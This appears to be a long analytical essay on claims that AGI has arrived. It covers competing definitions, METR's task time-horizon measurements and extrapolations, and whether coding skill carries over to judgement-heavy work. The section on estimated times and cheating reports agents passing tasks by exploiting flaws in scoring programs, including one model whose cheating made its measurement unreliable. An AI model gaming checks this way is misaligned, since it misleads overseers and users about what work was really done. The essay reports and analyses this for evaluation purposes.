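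The weak point is inferring the rest of a system's abilities from a sample of them. As Chollet argued about chess, that inference is safer for people than for machines. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who are on the same side as Chen, concede that it fails for models whose training is tuned to the exam. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also challenge the inference, citing an experiment in which language models often rated news sources the same way people did, yet gave confident verdicts where the evidence was thin and people held back. Their essay has aged badly in places, since it plays down AI's mathematics as the recombination of existing techniques on sometimes obscure problems. But it is still reasonable to ask for wider evidence from a machine than from a person.

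Other critics object that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that a big enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we have no need to infer intelligence in language models because their known mechanism, statistical prediction of text, explains their behaviour. This argument seems too broad, because people would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists one day explained everything they do by the firing of neurons. Maudlin is right about the word "intelligence", but his point doesn't affect which jobs a system can do.

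Learning is a harder problem for Chen and colleagues. Critics say that models need vastly more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who took one. That reply works for skills a model already has, but an employer whose procedures change next month needs someone who can learn the new ones. They also say that even coding agents typically act only when a user starts them, but that this lack of autonomy doesn't matter because an oracle that only answers questions can still be intelligent. That may be true, but many definitions of AGI require more than an oracle. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, criticizes them for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

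### Who moved the goalposts

In September 2026 the advisory firm Forrester accused the critics of raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. The complaint has some historical basis. Musser recalls in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that whenever programs mastered something like chess or Go, the field redefined the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart.

Learning on the job, however, is an old requirement. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a graduate student, who wanted systems that could acquire general knowledge as well as reason with it. In the 2000s a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel required AGI to learn to solve problems that it didn't know about when it was created. OpenAI's charter,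 which sets the bar at outperforming people at most valuable work, dates from 2018, the year in which *AGI is Here* imagines someone asking the question. The list in that post dates from 2026, when its author already knew which abilities had arrived, and it leaves out learning, although the post acknowledges that people often use "AGI" to include it.

Goertzel is unconvinced by Astra. He told Musser that he could do everything it does, only more slowly, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first objection is odd because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would meet most definitions of AGI.

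Sloan has a better version of the argument about the past. Suppose that in 2020, just after the GPT-3 paper came out, a time traveller showed the researchers behind it a laptop connected to the models of 2026. Sloan has no doubt that they would call it AGI. At first, they probably would. But they would be assuming that the models could learn a new job, because everyone they had met who could write a working program from a description and then discuss contract law was a clever person who could also do that. If they kept the laptop and gave one of the models a colleague's work for three months, they would find, as Forrester did with Astra, that its learning "dies with the run", and some of them would stop calling it AGI.

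So even if people in 2018 would have called today's agents AGI, the agents may not do what those people expected AGI to do. Sloan comes close to saying this when he contrasts the models' "immediate generality" with the "eventual generality" of a diligent human. He also suspects that people in the industry hesitate to call the models AGI because it feels as if more should have changed. That is a sensible reason, because if they expected AGI to transform most work and the models haven't, either companies are slow to adopt the models or the models aren't what they expected.

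Some advocates have weakened the criteria for AGI. To its credit, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* uses criteria that the firm published in August 2025, a year before Astra. Forrester's general definition requires software that acts autonomously across domains, but the stage the firm says Astra has reached requires only effective action "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is close to what people usually call narrow AI.

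Jensen Huang has twice said that AGI has arrived. Kahn reports that in March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that we had already achieved AGI, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 agents building Nvidia at zero. In September he said that AGI had arrived with Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He does, because Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra, but that doesn't make his claim false.

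Huxiu draws the opposite conclusion from the dispute, arguing that it would be over if AGI had really arrived. That doesn't follow either, because people who define AGI so differently could still disagree about whether it had arrived.

### Whether you can hire it

Sequoia also suggests that AGI is here when you can hire an agent, a practical test it credits to the investor Sarah Guo. It lists products that people can already "hire", including Harvey's agents as junior lawyers, Juicebox as a recruiter and XBOW as a security tester that looks for holes by trying to break in.

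The list is impressive, but each product on it is specialized, with its own harness built by people who know the trade. AGI Society similarly argues that abilities spread over several systems don't automatically belong to any one of them. Its example is OpenAI, whose internal model generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof while Astra only formalized and checked it. A general worker would be one system that could do the lawyer's job this month and the recruiter's the next.

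A commenter on *AGI is Here* proposed a version that avoids this problem. In this version, AGI should be able to do most fully remote jobs that need only email or text and that an average person could do after training. The words "after training" make this much harder than Sequoia's test, because employers usually accept that a recruit will start out weak but expect them to stop repeating mistakes within a few weeks.

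Brockman thinks that notes may be enough for this. He told Stratechery that whether a system keeps its memories inside the model or on a scratchpad is a detail, and that writing things down has worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. He may be right. An insurer could test this by putting an agent with a notebook on its claims desk beside a human trainee and checking whether the agent improves as much over a month. If it does, where it stores its memories won't matter to the insurer.

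An agent also needs judgement to keep a job. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months. The loss proves little, because new shops with human managers often lose money too. The late rent is stronger evidence of poor judgement, since most managers know when rent is due.

### Which version survives

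Advocates of the arrival claim disagree about which system crossed the line:

| Who | What crossed the line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sloan | GPT-3 (2020) | One model beat specialized models at many tasks |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Chatbots of 2023 | Competence at tasks nobody trained them for |
| Chen and colleagues | Language models by early 2026 | Evidence that would satisfy us in a person |
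| Sequoia Capital | Coding agents, around the start of 2026 | Iteration added to knowledge and reasoning |
| *AGI is Here* | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 (February 2026) | Thinking, planning, pursuing goals, flexibility |
| Forrester | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Forrester's own criteria for a first stage |

The strongest argument that AGI has already arrived is based on the range of tasks language models can take on. They take on a very wide variety that nobody trained them for, and calling this "artificial general intelligence" fits the plain meaning of the words. This argument does not depend on coding agents.

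Coding agents matter more to a somewhat stronger claim, which *AGI is Here* calls "minimum viable AGI". It holds that these systems are now general enough, and good enough at carrying out a plan and recovering from errors, that calling them AGI is reasonable, though not required. This claim is also defensible, at least for computer work that gives clear feedback. But the author said he was not trying to make a rigorous argument about what counts as AGI, and we can't infer from the label whether a system can do jobs it hasn't yet done.

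Most people who hear that AGI has arrived probably take it to mean that a machine can now step into most desk jobs and learn them as a person would. That version of the claim fails, because neither the recruiting story nor the olympiad medals support it, and several advocates concede that learning is still missing or short-lived.

Brockman's statements fit the weaker versions of the argument. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that when journalists asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggered anything in a contract. He told Stratechery that either the previous model, Astra, or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting when people will start using the term AGI, which could happen before any agent has kept a job for a year.

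## What the length of tasks agents can finish does and does not show

The trend claim, that measured progress shows AGI is near, relies heavily on one chart, first published in March 2025 by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. The chart plots each leading model's release date against its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. By November 2026 the longest horizons had reached about 40 hours, a full work week, and were doubling every three to four months.

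It is easy to extend that line to tasks that take a person a work year. The result bears on AGI only if METR's tasks resemble real work, the trend continues, and finishing tasks of a certain length would amount to AGI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing how long people take to finish tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and working out from examples how to convert a data file takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a financial trading simulator run 30 times faster.

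For all but the shortest tasks, the people are mostly contractors with about five years of relevant experience, and METR pays them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing quickly. METR then sets the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, since √(1 × 4) = 2.

Next, METR runs each model on the same tasks, several times per task, and a program scores the results as successes or failures. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve is

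p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 1/2 whatever the value of *b*.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, or 8 hours. Then 0.8 = 1 / (1 + (1/5)^b), so (1/5)^b must be 1/4, which makes *b* about 0.86. With both numbers fixed, the formula gives the chance of success at any length:

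| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 99% |
| 3 hours | 90% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 200 hours | 20% |
| 2,000 hours | 3% |

So a model with a horizon of a work week may be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person 12 minutes. The 12-minute figure is an illustration, because nobody has measured it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

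The shape of the curve relating success to task length is also a choice. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler rule, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Under that rule, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours, a third as long. In METR's recent data, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so agents fail at short tasks more often than this rule predicts.

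An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) show in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this is typical. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve, all of an AI's runs on a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but they actually do 83% of the time. Rerunning a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate would suggest, while a user who has learned which tasks an agent can do may get a success rate far above 50%.

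METR's hours measure how hard a task is for people. A 40-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run for 40 hours, which is another common misreading. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From two seconds to a work week

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, while its o3, from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Progress already seemed faster toward the end. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025).

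In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks in the test from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Part of this drop came from the change in tasks rather than from new models. On the new tasks, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

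Even the larger set soon became too easy. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least sometimes, and four reliably. With so few tasks left that a model might fail, it is hard to distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 30-hour one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. In May, after an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored about 17 hours, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

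METR published its replacement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

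These are some of the estimates along the way:

| Model | Release | Task set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Original | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Original | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.1 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1.1 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 1.1 | 17 hours | 3.1 hours |
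| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | November 2026 | About 40 hours | |

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR happened to pick easy tasks, every model would look better, but the slope of the trend would barely change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that shift equals only about four months of progress.

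### Extending the line to a work year

A work year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times the current horizon of 40 hours, so the horizon has to double about 5.6 times to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 20 months from November 2026, until mid-2028. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, it takes almost 40 months, until early 2030.

Those dates are for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon stays a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, reaching an 80% success rate on year-long tasks takes another 2.3 doublings. That moves the dates to the spring of 2029 and the middle of 2031.

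These are estimates of when an AI might complete half of a set of self-contained, mostly software tasks that would each take a newcomer a year, not of when AGI will arrive. The imagined specialist that codes perfectly but cannot learn to work at a claims desk would pass that test without being AGI under any of the definitions compared earlier.

Sequoia Capital's January 2026 essay, which declared that AGI had arrived, also contained an extrapolation of this kind. The firm assumed that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes and that this duration would double about every seven months. It expected them to complete a full day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037.

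Judging by METR's tests, Sequoia's forecast was much too cautious. Its word "reliably" is closer to an 80% horizon than to a 50% one, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was already about three hours in April 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, it reached a full working day in September 2026, more than a year earlier than Sequoia forecast. At the current pace, agents' 80% horizon would then reach a year's work in 2029, rather than in 2034 as Sequoia forecast.

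Data on real work inside AI companies suggest that Sequoia may have been too optimistic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, compares METR-style extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, into METR's units. This gave the best models of 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal tasks and 177 times Google's. By those estimates, agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, shorter than the half hour Sequoia started from.

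The size of that gap is uncertain. The 26.7 hours is a conversion, not a METR measurement, and it is more than three times the 8 hours you get by taking a fifth of Astra's horizon. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, whereas METR had people complete every task in its original set at least once before using it. But even a 20-fold gap, instead of a 133-fold one, would be the difference between giving an agent a day's work and giving it half an hour's.

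### How far the tasks resemble real work

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks differ from ordinary jobs. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgements about what is worth doing. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be checked automatically, as these can.

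The same paper provides the best evidence that this doesn't ruin the trend. The researchers scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and changing surroundings. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of equal length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messy half. If that holds more widely, agents' performance on real work will follow the same trend as METR's chart, but some fixed period later.

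It is uncertain how widely this holds, because even the messiest of those tasks came with a scoring program, and most office work doesn't. When METR's researchers later judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores, performance dropped substantially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, models were still weaker than people on tasks that call for judgement.

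The human times also depend on how well the person knows the code, and METR's contractors had never seen it before. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a handful of real problems from METR's own software, and found that the people who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. One problem, an error message, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On another, the maintainer needed 20 minutes, while the contractor spent almost two hours and produced a fix that still needed changes. The AI agents performed as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

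If those ratios hold for a horizon of 40 hours, the "week of work" might take an experienced employee between two and eight hours. The sample is tiny, and the ratios may overstate the gap on longer tasks, because much of a contractor's extra time goes on finding things out, which takes up a smaller share of a longer task. METR itself advises readers to picture a new hire or a freelancer doing the work. An employer who wants to know whether an agent could replace someone with ten years at the firm should expect a much shorter horizon than the headline number.

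A horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the AI. This is clearly true of METR's software tasks, but it may not be true of other work. Nguyen and Fithian note that human time and difficulty for the AI were only weakly related when METR tried the method on questions about videos, and that another team found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. No single horizon therefore describes a model, and the trend claim needs a separate trend line for each kind of work.

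### Estimated times, missing failures and cheating

The longest tasks matter most for any extrapolation, but they have the weakest data. METR lacked usable human timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used an expert's estimate instead. Among tasks of eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only 5 of 31, mostly because long tasks are impractical to time. Timing four engineers on a 30-hour task takes three weeks of skilled labour, and some of them will give up.

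Leaving out the people who give up creates another bias, which makes the models look worse than they are. If three engineers give up on a task and a fourth finishes it in six hours, METR rates it as a six-hour task, though it is harder than that. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could be biased too. If stronger engineers tend to work on the harder tasks, those tasks look shorter than they are, and growth looks slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

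Another problem, raised by Nguyen and Fithian, is that equal multiples on the chart are not equal gains. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the models' results and compared this with the human times. Among tasks that took humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. So an AI could go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. One likely reason is that, in METR's recordings, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

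The two statisticians don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and outside that range the relation is close to a straight line. They warn that the increase in difficulty from a 40-hour task to a 400-hour one may not match the increase from a 4-hour task to a 40-hour one. If difficulty levels off somewhere beyond a week, horizons could jump with little real progress, and if it rises steeply, they could stall while models keep improving.

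An agent can also sometimes pass a task's scoring program without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in how the program checks answers. According to Metavert, reviewers in a May 2026 METR risk report judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

Cheating made the measurement unreliable for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust. The lowest is closest to what an employer would care about, because cheating doesn't get the task done. But it may understate what the model could do if it didn't cheat, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

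Some of these defects make the estimated horizons too long and others make them too short, so together they don't show that the horizons are too high. But they do make it unwise to draw conclusions from the difference between, say, 30 hours and 50.

### Whether the trend will continue

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives a good reason to expect a slowdown. It argues that task lengths have grown fast since 2024 because companies rapidly increased reinforcement learning, which started as a small share of their computing budgets. Companies can cheaply increase it tenfold only while that share is small. The author's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, with task lengths again doubling every seven months.

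One commenter thought the slowdown had already begun, because the 80% horizons had risen quickly until o3 and then returned to their earlier, slower growth. Opus 4.6's 70 minutes fit that slower trend almost exactly. Since the 50% and 80% horizons had always moved together, the jump in the 50% horizon looked partly like noise. Mythos Preview weakened that argument in April, because its 80% horizon was more than twice as long as Opus 4.6's. METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling is also almost the same as the post's 3.5. The slowdown had therefore not appeared by late 2026, although the change of task set makes the comparison rough. The post's reasoning allows another year for it to appear.

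Others expect the opposite. AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. That August, tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR had measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. A commenter replied that this was strong evidence against the scenario, whose curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. Models did fall short of four hours that year. GPT-5.2, released that December, had an 80% horizon of about 66 minutes, and even Mythos Preview was below four hours the following April.

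Task length could still be growing faster than exponentially even though it missed one such curve. The doubling time did fall, from seven months over the long run to three or four. But faster-than-exponential growth requires it to keep falling, and METR's estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days in January 2026 and about 110 days (3.6 months) with the newest data. A single change of pace around 2024 explains these numbers at least as well. METR also reports that for models up to March 2025, a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date.

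The best argument that agents' time horizons will grow faster in the future is that very long projects can be divided into shorter tasks. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failed test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project splits fairly well, and teams always break up projects that take years. She suggests that most big software projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an AI that can do 80-hour tasks could manage projects of almost any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces, and the time horizon would jump from weeks to years.

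Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into smaller pieces will fully work, and the doubt seems justified. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers with no view of the whole can finish it might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and don't tire of paperwork, so they could plan and document far more thoroughly than human teams do. Cotra had already seen agents complete very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

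Outside the test set, the evidence for a lasting speed-up covers a narrower range of work than METR's chart suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures of progress, but notes that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their training and answers are easy to check. It is reasonable to forecast that the length of software tasks agents can finish will keep growing quickly for another year or two, but METR's chart doesn't contain the evidence needed to extend that rate to other kinds of work.

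### Whether some length of task amounts to AGI

Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, as the task length to forecast. They drew on the AI researcher Richard Ngo's idea of a "1-month AGI", a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do a task. Such a system could start companies and make scientific discoveries. They also reasoned that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might learn a company's practices as they do.

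The researchers' central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, but at the current pace it will arrive in mid-2027. As they said, a system with that horizon would still not be Ngo's 1-month AGI, because they test software and research tasks and Ngo's idea covers tasks in general. They still expected such a system to be quite general, because different AI abilities had improved together in the past.

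At the other extreme, they note that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. If a system can do anything a human expert can do, at least half the time, its success rate never falls below 50%, however long the task. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so on this view METR's line would have to bend sharply upward before AGI could arrive.

When METR's researchers applied their method to their own contractors, they measured a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours. They consider this artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged contractors to abandon hard tasks for easier ones. Models passed this measured human horizon in 2025, but that isn't proof of AGI, because a model and a person with the same horizon can differ in almost everything else.

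A year-long task also differs from a year in a job. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. By that rule, most jobs consist of short tasks. A claims handler at an insurer may settle several thousand claims a year, spending half an hour on each, so a horizon of 40 hours is far more than the job needs. But the handler also gets better at the job over the year, and no horizon, however long, measures whether an agent does too.

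## Why skill at coding might not carry over to other work

Coding agents might finish year-long software projects and still be poor at hiring, negotiating or deciding what to research. Critics who expect this consider the agents narrow, meaning that their ability depends on features of software that most other work lacks. If little ability transfers from the tasks a system was trained on to different ones, the trend in software tasks is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

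Critics give three reasons to expect that skill at coding won't carry over much to other work. Computers can't check the results of most work, agents don't retain what they learn on the job, and they need far more examples than people do to learn something.

### Karpathy's change of mind

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025. By December he had become an enthusiast and, as Wiblin recounts, was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

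Karpathy made the "slop" remark in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He also complained that agents don't remember what a user tells them, and that they kept misreading a program of his because it didn't follow the usual patterns. He thought such faults would take about a decade to fix, but for everyday programming, the models released about a month later, in November 2025, fixed them.

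But Karpathy's December remarks were about programming, and writing better code doesn't give an agent a lasting memory. His reversal is good evidence that agents had become useful to an expert programmer, but weak evidence about other work. It also shows how quickly complaints about this year's agents go out of date, so anyone arguing that agents are narrow needs to give a reason why their faults will last.

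### Work that a computer can't check

The best-known reason goes like this:

1. Recent progress came largely from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
2. Much valuable work has no quick, automatic check.
3. Skill gained on checkable tasks carries over only partly to other work.
4. So progress on other work will be slower.

The conclusion depends on a premise that people often leave out, which is that skill at coding doesn't fully carry over to other work. If training on code made a model just as good at everything else, it wouldn't matter that nobody can score everything else automatically.

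Some evidence suggests that models improve most at the skills they are trained on. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in programming and mathematics, but it did not find the same pattern on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming in which models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that setup. If that is the reason, the acceleration did not extend even to a skill close to the trained ones. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but limited that judgement to "verifiable tasks".

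Other work is hard to train on partly because scoring it can take so much expert time. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had experts rate objections to philosophical positions, and even a short objection took 5 to 15 minutes. In the Nvidia training setup described earlier, a computer scored 1,024 attempts in every round. At ten minutes per attempt, one expert would need about 170 hours, or a full working month, to score one round. For some work, waiting for results is a bigger obstacle than scoring time, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

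Many jobs produce work that a computer can partly check. For example, it can confirm that a bookkeeper's accounts balance, but accounts that balance can still be wrong. Much work has no quick, automatic check, but a partial check may be enough to train an AI system.

The premise about partial transfer is the most disputed. Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, do well on cases like those in their training and badly on others. A June 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 fits this view (METR, 2026). METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman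 and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) call such profiles "jagged" because a model can match experts at hard tasks and then fail at something most people find simple.

### Code, graders and general habits

One reply is that code can do almost any work on a computer. An agent that can write programs can also fill in a spreadsheet, search ten thousand emails or draw up a budget. This greatly widens what a coding agent can attempt, but automating a job also takes knowledge of how people do it, which the imagined specialist lacked.

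Another reply is that the scorer doesn't have to be a test suite. People can rate a model's answers, as they did when companies trained the first chatbots, or another AI model can grade them against written criteria. Cooper and colleagues suggest grading arguments instead of conclusions. Experts can often agree on whether a particular objection to utilitarianism is any good, even though nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory.

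Training teaches a model to satisfy its grader, even when the grader is wrong. One argument in the collection by Cooper and colleagues claims to derive a moral duty from two plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true. A critic objects that the first fact already contains an "ought". The three experts who rated this objection gave it 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1 for strength, because the first fact only reports what someone believes. They much preferred the objection that the "ought" is hidden in the second fact, since calling her moral beliefs true implies that people ought to act on them.

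Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored the bad objection 0.9. If it had been used as a grader during training, it would have rewarded a mistake that sounds like a good point. Opus 4 dates from 2025 and newer models are probably better graders, but the example shows that a model grader is only as reliable as its judgement.

General habits learned from coding may still transfer. A model that learns to debug also learns to check its work, notice a failure and try something else, which is useful in most jobs. As a small example, Claude Opus 5.5 made a strategy game more fun for Simon Willison, an improvement that no test suite measures.

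The 2025 results of Cooper and colleagues offer some evidence both for and against the idea that skills carry over to other work. Models with greater general capabilities also rated philosophical arguments better, though probably nobody had trained them to do so. But reasoning at length before answering typically didn't improve a model's ratings, even though lengthy reasoning is what training on mathematics and code had improved most.

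### METR's two judgement tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models had to design new tests of what AI systems can do, for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. This task is a good check on the narrowness argument because a designer has to decide what is worth measuring, and the scorers are the people who would use the tests.

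Press accounts of the result are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal gives the same two findings, but the summary above the article goes further and states that no model cleared the bar. Both findings can be true if the bar marked a competent attempt and METR wanted something better before using it. On that reading, the best models went from producing bad designs to passable ones in a year, but METR still wouldn't use them.

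A count of zero is also hard to interpret without knowing how many human proposals METR would accept. If it rejects nine in ten of its own researchers' ideas for evaluations, a handful of rejected AI designs is little evidence that AI does worse than people, but if it accepts half of them, the gap between the two is wide.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR probably used the collection by Cooper and colleagues, one of five tests that METR (2026) gave Opus 5.5 in September. The collection has 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Raters judged how central each critique's target is to the position, how strong the attack is, whether its claims are correct and how clear it is, then gave the critique an overall rating from 0 to 1.

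One of the two scoring rules compares critiques of the same position in pairs. If a model orders a pair differently from the human rater, the penalty is the difference between the two human ratings; otherwise it is zero. The model's error is the average penalty over all pairs. Suppose the human rated three critiques 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. A model that swaps only the top two has an error of 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. A model that puts the best critique last gets two pairs wrong, for an error of (0.4 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.43.

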